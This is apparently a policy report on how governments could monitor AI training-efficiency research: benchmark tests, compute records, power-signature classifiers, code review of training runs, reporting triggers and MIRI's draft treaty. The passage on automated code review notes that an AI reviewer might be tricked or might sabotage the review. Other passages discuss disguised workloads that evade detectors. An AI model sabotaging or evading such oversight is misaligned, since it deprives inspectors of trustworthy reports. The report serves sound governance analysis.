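Ai2's *DataDecide* (2025) directly tested whether small models can be used to choose training text for larger ones. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets and compared their scores on ten tests. When two datasets were compared, the one that scored better at 150 million parameters also scored better at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

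None of the eight methods that fit a trend across model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. This may not count against the multi-size test, because choosing between datasets is easier than estimating a gain. A ranking at one size can correctly identify the better dataset without showing how much compute that dataset saves. When the jump in size is small, error in the trend can also outweigh the information added by testing more sizes.

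The jump in DataDecide was fairly small. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, going from 150 million to 1 billion takes about 44 times as much compute, whereas going from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP is a 10,000-fold increase. The results also depended on the benchmark. Predicting results from small runs took much less compute for MMLU and ARC, two collections of exam-style questions, than for HellaSwag, where a model completes descriptions of everyday situations. Scores on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, were hard to predict at every size. An office that tested data on one benchmark could therefore get a very different answer from one that used another.

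Researchers could check forecasts over a wider range of training compute with the Marin project's Delphi models, which span a factor of about 33,000. They could fit a curve to the losses of the smaller models and compare its prediction for the largest model with the actual loss. This would show how well a forecast works for a known recipe, but forecasting the difference between two recipes is harder. An error of half a percent in loss may be acceptable when forecasting a single recipe, but it can change the estimated gain of one recipe over another by almost 10 percent under the conversion that Qiu and colleagues use.

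Wen and colleagues, who are Marin researchers, have already made one such forecast about the difference between two optimizers. They predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is disputed, and a well-tuned comparison at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP would test it. Running each optimizer once would cost about $15,000 in total at the rental price used below, so independent testers could settle this kind of dispute for less than the price of one H100 server.

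### The cost of testing 50 methods a year

This estimate assumes an office rents H100s at $1.80 an hour and uses 40 percent of their peak speed, so a run of 10^21 FLOP costs $1,250. To test each claim, the office trains models with the old and new methods, running each method 50 times at 10^18 FLOP, 20 times at 10^19, ten times at 10^20 and five times at 10^21. These runs total 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per claim, or about $15,600. The office tests the ten most promising methods again at 10^22 FLOP, with three runs each for the old and new methods.

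| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 50 claims at four levels of compute | $0.78 million |
| Larger tests | Ten claims, six runs each at 10^22 FLOP | $0.75 million |
| Failed and repeated runs | One quarter of the chip costs above | $0.38 million |
| Staff | Three engineers at $250,000 each, including overheads | $0.75 million |
| Total | | $2.7 million |

The main tests alone would use about 50 H100s all year. At $4 per chip per hour, the total would rise to about $5 million. The office could save money by reusing one set of baseline runs to test several optimizers, but it could not reuse them for methods that change the data or the architecture. Either way, the cost is small next to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for one training run at the American thresholds.

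The estimate leaves out methods that are only useful on many chips, such as the technique for splitting long texts over a cluster. A faster way of moving data between thousands of chips would need its own test on hardware the office doesn't have. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, because each test would need a capable starting model and a set of tasks.

AI agents could reduce the staff costs, but they would need supervision. Prime Intellect found that its agents did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, so they dropped some promising ideas, possibly including SOAP, a form of which later became part of a record-setting program. The agents also rarely tried removing parts. When the researchers had one agent do so, it removed harmful components and saved about 20 steps. An agent in a testing office could make the same mistakes with a small lab's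 method, and wrongly rejecting a method would attract less attention than wrongly praising one.

### Models that beat their compute

An office can also work backwards from finished models. It collects the training compute and test scores of many models and, as Ho and colleagues did, fits a line for the ability that each amount of compute normally buys at a given date. The difference between a model's measured ability and the line is its residual. A positive residual means that the model did better than others with the same compute, and its size can be expressed as a saving in compute:

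implied gain = e^(residual/a)

Here a is the slope of the line. With Ho and colleagues' average slope of 0.168, a residual of 0.4 above the line would imply a gain of about 11. But the slope differs between model families. With the slopes behind their lowest and highest estimates of yearly progress, the same residual would imply a gain of 6.5 or 57. The residual may be good enough to decide which model to investigate, but it is a very rough measure of how much better the model's methods are.

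Comparing models against a trend line also misses small improvements. Suppose ordinary differences between developers scatter models around the line with a standard deviation of a factor of three in compute, and the office investigates any model more than two standard deviations above it. A new method would then need a gain of about 9 to raise an average model to that threshold, so an optimizer with a gain of 1.2 would not stand out. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of models will cross the threshold by chance, or roughly five false alarms a year if the office checks 200 models annually.

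Several things other than a new training method can produce a high residual:

- Distillation makes a model's own training compute look too small, as does starting from an existing model and counting only the further training.
- Test questions in the training data raise scores without raising ability. New or hidden questions can expose this.
- More compute at use lets a model try several answers or reason for longer. The office can rerun the test with the same limit for every model.
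- Specialization lets a small model do well on one narrow task. A line fitted to general-purpose models is a poor guide to what such a model should score.

Pretraining loss would avoid some of these problems, because an office could measure it before any later training and without having the model reason at length. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is calculated directly from loss. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that it ignores everything after pretraining and that different tokenizers and datasets give different figures. In the data OpenAI released, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities although they were released almost three years apart. If developers published perplexity on a shared text together with training compute, the residual would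 be a cleaner test of pretraining methods, but it would still miss advances like those that separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which looked like the kind of advance that a residual should reveal. It had 27 million parameters, was trained on only 1,000 tasks, and scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. A general language model of HRM's size would probably score close to zero.

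Wang and colleagues credited HRM's results to a brain-inspired network design with one slow part and one fast part. Posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* by ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize tested HRM on tasks it had kept hidden, then removed or replaced parts of the model to see which ones mattered.

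*ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary by samot-gc, reports that HRM scored 32 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and only 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 score was impressive for such a small model, but it was 9 points below the original claim. An independent reproduction by jyesawtellrickson, described in *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, also found the results fragile, especially on ARC-AGI-2.

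HRM's two-speed hierarchy contributed little to its score. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that replacing it with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about 5 points. Most of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer, and from training on many altered copies of each puzzle. A developer who copied the hierarchy into a language model would have missed these main sources of the gain. HRM also learned a separate label for each puzzle, which ties it to puzzles it has trained on.

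HRM's refinement loop was still a real finding, though one limited to puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau used the same idea in the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. ARC Prize explains that all the important training these models do on a particular task happens at test time, so a compute count that stopped before the test would be too low.

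Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one H100, which would cost about $8. The company attributes the score largely to a design built around the structure of the grids, and doesn't claim that such a model can replace a general one. HRM scored lower on hidden tasks than its developers had claimed, so this model needs to be tested on hidden tasks too.

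The order of ARC Prize's analysis is useful to a monitoring office. ARC Prize first tested the model on hidden tasks and found how much of the score was real, then removed parts and found where the score came from. With only a high residual to go on, the office would have identified the right model but misunderstood why it scored well.

### Choosing a test and someone to run it

The tests suit different claims, and an office with a small budget could combine them.

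| Test | Cost to the office | Delay | False alarms | Missed advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun | Close to zero, since contestants pay for the chips | Days to months after an idea appears | Tricks for one small model; software upgrades | Methods that need long runs, large models or different data |
| AlgoPerf | Staff and chips for every entry | Until the next competition | Fewer, because entries face several tasks | New architectures and data; gains that appear only at scale |
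| Multi-size test | About $2.7 million a year for 50 claims | Weeks for each method | Poor tuning of the old method; a trend that bends | Secret methods; methods for large clusters |
| Residuals | One or two analysts, plus the cost of checking suspicious models | Until someone releases a strong model | Distillation, leaked questions and extra compute at use | Small gains; methods that no finished model uses |

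The speedrun would work best as a source of ideas to test. Contestants post their code, and many of the changes that lowered the record time in mid-2025 had not appeared anywhere else at the time, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. An office that read the contest's records could find ideas that a journal search would miss, then pick the ones that seem likely to scale and test them at several model sizes.

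A university consortium or a national AI institute could run the multi-size tests. Marin already has suitable code and experience, and it could share its baseline runs with the testers. But a group that develops its own methods has an interest in the results, so someone else should choose the settings for competing methods, or at least check them. Large developers have the most chips and know best what works at scale. They probably run such tests already but have commercial reasons not to share the results.

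Tracking residuals requires a different kind of organization. Epoch AI already collects training compute and test scores, and could regularly list the models that score unusually far above the trend. Someone would still have to keep a set of hidden test questions and get access to the models, as ARC Prize did with HRM. Outsiders could not run any of these tests on start-ups that publish neither their methods nor their models.

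## Watching compute use and the move to large training runs

A start-up that publishes nothing still has to buy or rent chips, and a university lab usually gets them through a grant or a shared cluster. These arrangements leave records that can show how much compute a group has and sometimes what kind of program it runs, but rarely whether it has found a better training method. A monitoring office has a better chance of detecting such a method when a developer first uses it in a large training run, because large clusters are much harder to hide.

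### What the records contain

No single organization holds all the records of a group's compute.

| Record | Holder | Typical contents | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster allocation | University or national computing center | Lead researcher, project description, chip-hours granted | Ideas that came after the application; results |
| Job log | The same center | User, number of chips, start and end times, often memory use and power draw | The purpose of the job and the method it tests |
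| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Customer, payments, type of chip, hours rented | Work on the customer's own chips or with other providers |
| Grant | Government agency or foundation | Aims, staff, budget, progress reports | Privately funded work; small experiments outside the plan |
| Chip purchase | Manufacturer, reseller and buyer | Buyer, type and number of chips, delivery address | What the chips do; later moves and resale |

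Job logs are the most detailed records of compute use. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes public logs from a cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 chips. The logs show when each job ran, how heavily it used the processors, how much memory it used and how much data it read and wrote. The cluster's operators removed all information that could identify users. An office would need the names to connect a job with a research group, but they would also let it see what every student on the cluster was running.

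Such logs are too large to review by hand. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) mentions a Shanghai AI Lab dataset of 880,000 job traces from six months of 2023, or almost 4,800 a day.

A cloud bill gives an upper limit on a customer's training compute:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds rented

Eight H100s rented for 3.6 days could perform at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 10^21 at 40 percent of peak speed. The bill would look the same whether the customer trained one model, made thousands of attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun or ran a chatbot.

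*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposal for cloud providers to act as "record keepers" for AI regulators. This would cover many start-ups and hobbyists but few academics, since most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no budget for cloud computing. It would also require strict limits on access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that systems for checking what chips are doing must protect user data and intellectual property, and that some could give a regulator far-reaching control over chips. It suggests, as one safeguard, letting chip owners supply the data voluntarily, with no remote monitoring.

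Grant records help identify groups that plan to work on training efficiency, but are less useful for learning what those groups discover, because researchers write applications before they do the work. Experiments as cheap as those behind the optimizer AdamW may not appear in a budget.

Purchase records would cover groups that own their chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make chips. But they want to find very large training runs, and they suggest that inspectors might exclude sites with only a few chips. They worry that developers could combine many smaller sites, but their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips, more than 600 times as many as an eight-chip server.

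### Finding a cluster of eight chips

About half of the innovations that Barnett traced needed no more than eight H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Scher did not study the question in depth, but the physical signs of such a cluster are weak. A server with eight H100s fits in an ordinary server room and draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car on a home charger.

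The usual ways of finding hidden AI facilities work best on large ones. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), governments can look for unusual energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions, but these signs reveal little about what software a facility runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite images, inspections and the records of companies that supply data centers. For work spread over small clusters, it describes whistleblowers and chain-of-custody records, which track each chip from owner to owner, as more promising.

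Even a very strict proposal would leave small clusters unmonitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The largest Delphi run would need approval, and Ai2's larger OLMo 3 model would probably be illegal. But runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

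A university lab could therefore repeat at least half of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue without coming under the treaty's compute monitoring. The draft would still ban some kinds of research at any scale. It presumably leaves small clusters unmonitored because monitoring them all would be impractical, and it relies on other measures to enforce the research ban.

Most of the servers on a complete list of small clusters would belong to people who never find a better training method, so the list would not identify the important groups.

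### Reviewing large runs for new methods

A group that wants to know whether its method works on large models eventually needs more chips or a partner who has them. Larger tests are easier to observe, so Scher proposes looking for new methods at this stage by reviewing the code of training runs on clusters that inspectors already monitor.

The proposal is part of a plan to halt the development of more capable AI, under which some AI research would be illegal. Someone who broke the ban might do small experiments on a secret cluster and then want a large, monitored one for the main training run. The review would work as follows:

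1. The organization doing the training submits the run to inspectors, with all the code it uses. The rule could apply to every run on a monitored cluster or only to runs above a set size, such as 10^22 FLOP.
2. A reviewer, which could be an AI system, checks that each algorithm in the code is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.
3. If the reviewer finds a new and relevant method, inspectors treat it as possible evidence of banned research.

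Automation is meant to protect trade secrets. In a related proposal to screen all code at high-risk organizations, Scher suggests that the reviewer could report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, without showing human inspectors how the algorithm works. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a similar "AI inspector" in its report on the automation of AI research. The inspector would read sensitive files, give the shortest possible answer, such as that nobody had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

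A government that only wants to follow efficiency research could use the same review without a ban. The reviewer would report that a large run used a method missing from the public record, and officials could then ask the developer about the method's likely effects. The code would not normally show who invented the method, so if a start-up had sold it to the developer, officials would have to learn that from the developer or a contract.

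Scher does not describe how to build the list of known methods, which may be the hardest part. A catalogue of papers and public code would supply some of the list. But closed developers have used unpublished methods for years, and reviewers checking their code for the first time could mistake dozens of these for new discoveries unless the developers had already added them to a confidential list.

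Reviewers would also need a rule for how different a method must be to count as new. A reviewer who knew only AdamW could easily classify Muon as new because the two work so differently. NorMuon is a harder case because it is only a small change to Muon. If reviewers counted every change of that size as new, they would flag almost every run, but if they ignored all such changes, a developer could accumulate a substantial gain from many of them.

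The size of training run at which review begins determines how much warning it gives. If review starts at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, reviewers would find a method when a developer was already using it in one of the world's largest runs. Developers probably test a new optimizer on several smaller models before risking it in such a run, so reviewers could find it months earlier if review started at 10^22 FLOP. But at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of that size costs only about $12,500, and reviewers would have far more runs to examine.

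Inspectors would also have to check that the submitted code was the code that ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. Each side would need to trust the data center doing the rerun not to leak its secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher notes that the AI reviewer would have to resist attempts to trick it, be good enough at the task, and not sabotage the review.

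The review's biggest gap is that it covers only monitored clusters. A group could develop a method on a small cluster and use it there without anyone reviewing the code. This matters more as efficiency improves, because a small run can then produce a more capable model. The review is therefore better suited to tracking methods that are moving into frontier training runs than to tracking groups that use many existing methods to catch up.

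Code review could also miss improvements in data, because a developer could switch to much better text without changing the training algorithm. In Patel and Han's small models, improvements in data produced larger gains than better training recipes. Scher proposes a separate review of training data, but the techniques for proving which data went into a model need more research. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a forbidden improvement. They might limit the amount of AI-generated text or the subjects it covers, but neither limit would apply to a better filter for ordinary web pages.

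Scher accepts that governments could misuse these measures to suppress legitimate research or carry out excessive surveillance. A review that only informs officials would carry less of this risk than one that lets them stop a run, but it would still give the government, or anyone who broke into its systems, access to some of the most valuable code in the industry.

### Telling training from other work

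Inspectors can learn something about what a chip is doing without seeing any code. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction; a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters; and an optimizer update, which changes them. Inference, in which a finished model answers questions, needs only the forward pass. These differences affect how much power and memory a chip uses from moment to moment.

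For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The optimizer update was the most useful clue, because it spends much of its time moving data through memory and so draws less power than the rest of the step.

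Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second of nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on one type of data center chip usually scored above 90 percent on another, but one trained on consumer chips often scored below 50 percent on data center chips. Software reports these readings, so an inspector who did not trust the chip's owner would need some protection against tampering. In both studies, accuracy fell for some deliberately disguised workloads.

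The chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the data center's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They used simulated power data, and they caution that other programs with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. They also designed the test to find one dominant training run. Their simulated data center always has four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which count as normal activity, so a small-scale research group's experiments would also be treated as background.

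In the latest test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on recordings of the electric current an H200 drew while doing permitted work. The detector flagged anything that looked different, and it caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. The method needs complete and honest recordings of the permitted work, and Kimpson tested it on only one chip and one small model.

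The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each chip in a 1,000-chip data center, inspectors would get about 2,700 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why good results on one chip may not be good enough for a large facility.

None of this would identify a better training algorithm. Training with AdamW and training with Muon both involve forward passes, backward passes and updates, so a correct classifier would label both as training. Muon's extra matrix multiplications might be recognizable in a very detailed recording, but a classifier would need examples of Muon to learn to recognize them. If an algorithm's inventors are keeping it secret, nobody else has those examples.

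Tang and colleagues used the MIT logs to train classifiers to tell which of 26 known neural networks a job was running. One simple method, a random forest, reached at best 93 percent accuracy, using about 60 seconds of chip measurements from the middle of each job. But the classifier had to choose one of the 26 names, so it would give a newly invented network the name of an old one. The labels also identified only the network, so a job with a new optimizer would have the same correct label as before.

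Kimpson's detector doesn't need examples of forbidden work, so in principle it could flag an undeclared change of optimizer. This could be useful at a data center that does the same work every day, but university researchers constantly change their models, data and batch sizes, so the detector would also flag much of their ordinary work. Scher similarly concludes that inspectors could rarely enforce a realistic ban on particular research by classifying chip activity.

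Workload classification could still support a code review. If a data center claims to run only finished models but the classifier detects training, that would show the data center had failed to submit a run for review. The reviewer would then examine the run's code for a new method.

### Which tools exist

At the end of 2026, the parts of such a system range from everyday products to ideas that nobody has built.

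| Tool | Exists | Still a proposal or in need of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster and cloud records | Job logs and bills | A body that collects them to follow efficiency research |
| Built-in chip measurements | Standard on Nvidia chips; public research code for classifying workloads | Protection against false readings |
| External power measurements | Tests on single chips; simulations of data centers | Tests at a real data center; tamper-proof meters |
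| Automated code review | Commercial tools that look for bugs and security flaws | Review for new training methods, with limited reports to inspectors |
| Proof of what a chip ran | Limited functions in Nvidia's Confidential Computing | Stronger versions that work between parties who distrust each other |
| Test hardware | An H200 with measuring equipment, hosted by Amodo Design | Shared clusters for testing and attacking the tools |

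IFP says the technologies for checking how others use their chips are immature, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on them. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would fund research, set goals, and build hardware testbeds where engineers could try to break the tools. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

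The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the simplest ones, contestants would solve a defined problem, such as identifying disguised workloads. In a larger contest, teams would get small clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or proving that another team had broken one. IFP also proposes a data center whose work outsiders could fully verify, and federal research programs at DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

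IFP wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. The agencies would combine satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. This would do little to find an eight-chip server in a university department. IFP also recommends that the US government keep track of sales of American chips, which could help with smaller buyers. However, it lists this among measures to extend the American lead in AI, not as a way to follow research.

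IFP is mainly concerned with the automation of research at the largest AI companies, so most of its proposals would help track advances from small-scale research only when someone scales them up. Better compute meters could reveal undeclared large runs, and secure AI inspectors could make companies more willing to allow inspections of their code.

An office could start testing automated code review without waiting for this hardware. It could give an AI reviewer the NanoGPT speedrun program that first used Muon and a list of methods published before then, and ask what was new. Current AI models were probably trained on text about Muon, so recent speedrun records would be a fairer test. The contest would supply many examples of original changes and minor adjustments, and the office could measure how often the reviewer confused the two.

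## Reporting duties, inspections and whistleblowers

Outsiders have little to read, test or measure when a start-up keeps its training methods secret and runs only small experiments. But its staff know what they have found, so a government could ask them about it, require them to report it, or pay whistleblowers who disclose it. Many of the stricter proposals come from MIRI, a research institute that favors an international halt to developing AI much smarter than people. MIRI's researchers want to enforce a ban on certain research, whereas a monitoring office might only want to know about it.

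### From a briefing to a ban

The table lists eight measures, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Measure | Who acts | What officials learn | Trigger | How officials could catch a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary briefing | Any group that agrees to talk | Whatever the group shares | An invitation, or a result the group thinks important | Later papers and models; no penalty |
| Report of a large gain | The group that measured it | The gain, the baseline and the test results | A measured gain above a set factor | Rerunning the tests; former employees |
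| Record-keeping | Groups on an official list | Code changes, experiment logs, meeting notes | A request from the office | Gaps between the records, chip logs and released models |
| Registration of plans | Listed groups and researchers | Aims and planned experiments | The start of a project | Results that don't fit the plan |
| Review before publication | Listed groups and researchers | Draft papers and code | The wish to publish | Searches for unreviewed papers and code |
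| Interview | Individual researchers | Their own work and what they know of others' | Past work on a restricted subject, or a tip | Separate interviews with colleagues |
| Inspection | Whoever controls the site | Files, machines and logs | Credible evidence of a violation | Direct examination, if inspectors have the right site |
| Ban | Everyone under the law | Nothing by itself | The definition of forbidden work | All of the methods above |

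Voluntary briefings need no new law. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable models should report safety-critical information to government and industry. The think tank IFP, which does not call for a halt, wants those developers to publish how much of their progress comes from better algorithms, better data, distillation and other sources. It recommends against requiring this by law and would reserve legal duties for information about risk management.

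Such figures would show how fast algorithms are improving inside closed companies, but not which outside groups had contributed. IFP considers the commercial risk manageable because the leading companies probably know most of this already. That reasoning does not apply to a start-up such as Flapping Airplanes, which plans to sell its technology to other AI firms. Its product would be methods that its rivals don't know, so it might agree to a confidential briefing but is unlikely to agree to a public one.

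Record-keeping lets officials check a claim later. Scher suggests keeping meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs, possibly with a signed ledger of code versions that nobody could alter unnoticed. Small groups already have many of these records, since programmers routinely track changes to their code. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports and makes false statements a crime. Scher expects these statements to cost little but to be ineffective against a very competent cheat. They also suit companies better than university labs, where a professor and four students have no separate divisions and may all have the same reasons to stay silent.

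Registering research plans has a precedent in the boards that review experiments on human subjects. Scher thinks its main benefit would be to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse, but accepts that the effects of research are hard to predict. In efficiency research, the plans would often be uninformative. The NanoGPT speedrun contestants whom METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If they had to register each idea, they would spend much of their time filling in forms. Officials would learn almost nothing from a plan broad enough to cover all the ideas, such as "try changes to the optimizer".

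China has shown how quickly a government can introduce registration. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, including several kinds of AI, to its export control list. Companies must register exports of all 40 immediately, before the rules are final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The duty covers sales, licenses and transfers of control to foreigners, but not researchers' plans. ChinaTalk interprets the registrations as a way to collect data before deciding which exports to license. Researchers asked to register their plans might similarly suspect that restrictions would follow.

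Review before publication would change daily work the most. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, such as in open code repositories, and that this would have to stop for high-risk subjects. Speedrun contestants set 82 records in about two years, or one every nine days, mostly by building on each other's code. A 30-day review of each change would nearly halt such a contest, though the same delay would be short for a journal article.

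### A sample reporting trigger

A duty to report large gains needs a rule that a lab can apply to its own results. The rule below is an illustration and does not come from any law or proposal:

> An organization must report a training method within 30 days if it measures a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.5 over a tuned baseline at two or more model sizes, and the largest model used at least ten times as much training compute as the smallest.

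The table applies the rule to three hypothetical methods. The last column assumes each trend continues unchanged to the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is a very long extrapolation.

| Method | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Report required? | Gain at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer with a constant small gain | 1.2 | 1.2 | No | 1.2 |
| Design that looks weak when small | 0.95 | 1.2 | No | 3.9 |
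| Better filter for training text | 1.8 | 1.6 | Yes | 0.9 |

In this example, the rule covers the one method that would eventually waste compute and misses the one that would save the most. Different numbers could have changed this result, but each case illustrates a real difficulty.

A constant gain of 1.2 is small, but ten such methods would give a gain of about 6 if their gains multiplied. That is roughly a year of progress at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate from test scores. A second clause could require a group to compare its whole training recipe with the one it used a year earlier and report any combined gain of 1.5 or more. This would catch improvements that accumulate within one lab, but not ten improvements from ten labs that a developer combines. Lowering the reporting threshold for single methods to 1.15 would catch each of those ten, but also many false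 claims based on poorly tuned baselines.

To catch the design that looks weak when small, the rule could also require a report whenever a method's gain rises by more than 20 percent over a tenfold increase in compute. This design's gain rises by 26 percent. But if each measured gain has a typical error of 10 percent, the rule would miss this design more than a third of the time, and would require a report on a method whose gain is really constant about one time in ten. A student who saw a gain of 0.95 in the first test would also probably drop the idea and never run the second, leaving nothing to report.

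The rule would have to name a set of tests, because a data filter that favors mathematical text might give a gain of 3 on mathematics tests and none on ordinary text. A group that publishes a cleaner dataset without training any models has measured no gain, so it does not have to report, even though data gave the largest gains in Patel and Han's small models.

Real methods are also hard to classify. The twofold efficiency gain that the Kimi team claimed for Muon would probably have required a report, but the gain of at most 1.4 times that Wen and colleagues found would not. FlashAttention would not have to be reported unless the rule counted chip-hours as well as FLOP.

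Checking a filed report by repeating the comparison at these two sizes would cost only about $3,000 in chip time, with the numbers of runs assumed earlier for the multi-size test. Detecting that a lab failed to file a report is much harder. The duty also depends on what a group has measured, so a lab could avoid it by testing at only one size, which would reward careless testing. The monitoring office could reduce this problem by accepting single-size results and running the second test itself.

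### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 would require reports, limit training compute and restrict some research. The United States and China would oversee the research restrictions at first. These would cover training methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop it. They would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored facilities. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

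An international office would class each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled activities. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The office could also move the boundary. According to MIRI, it could do so immediately when waiting would create a security risk, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected.

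It is unclear how much efficiency research the ban would cover. An optimizer with a gain of 1.2 does not "dramatically" reduce the compute a model needs. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the article that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. On that reading, it would include most of the work by small groups described in earlier sections, from AdamW to the NanoGPT speedrun.

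Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. Steady progress, at their estimate of threefold a year, would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. A single discovery could also bring a large, sudden gain; they estimate that the transformer was worth about two years of progress. Finally, approaches other than today's neural networks might need far less compute. All three reasons assume that governments have decided to stop the development of superintelligence. They are much weaker for someone who doubts that superintelligence is near or would be dangerous.

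To check compliance, each country would set up an agency that stays in contact with researchers near the restricted areas, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers while the researcher's own government watches for misconduct. They could also place auditors inside some organizations and monitor whether former AI researchers have jobs and where they work. Article IX of a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI authors, adds monitoring of the researchers' "whereabouts".

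Scher and colleagues think interviews are practical because there are few people to interview. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If one official can do four interviews a day for 220 days a year, six officials could interview all 5,000 staff annually, and 80 could interview all the conference attendees. Preparing for the interviews and checking the answers would take many more officials. A speedrun contestant who works at home and never attends a conference would be in neither group.

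An interview also reveals only what someone is willing to say. Scher suggests research into lie detection as an additional check. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs for all staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established them as a reliable screening tool.

The draft allows inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The governing council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. Twenty inspections a year would be useful for checking suspected secret data centers, but would cover very few of the hundreds of groups that probably have enough hardware for efficiency research. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* describes as about the size of a cluster in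 a well-funded university lab.

### Scher's 28 measures

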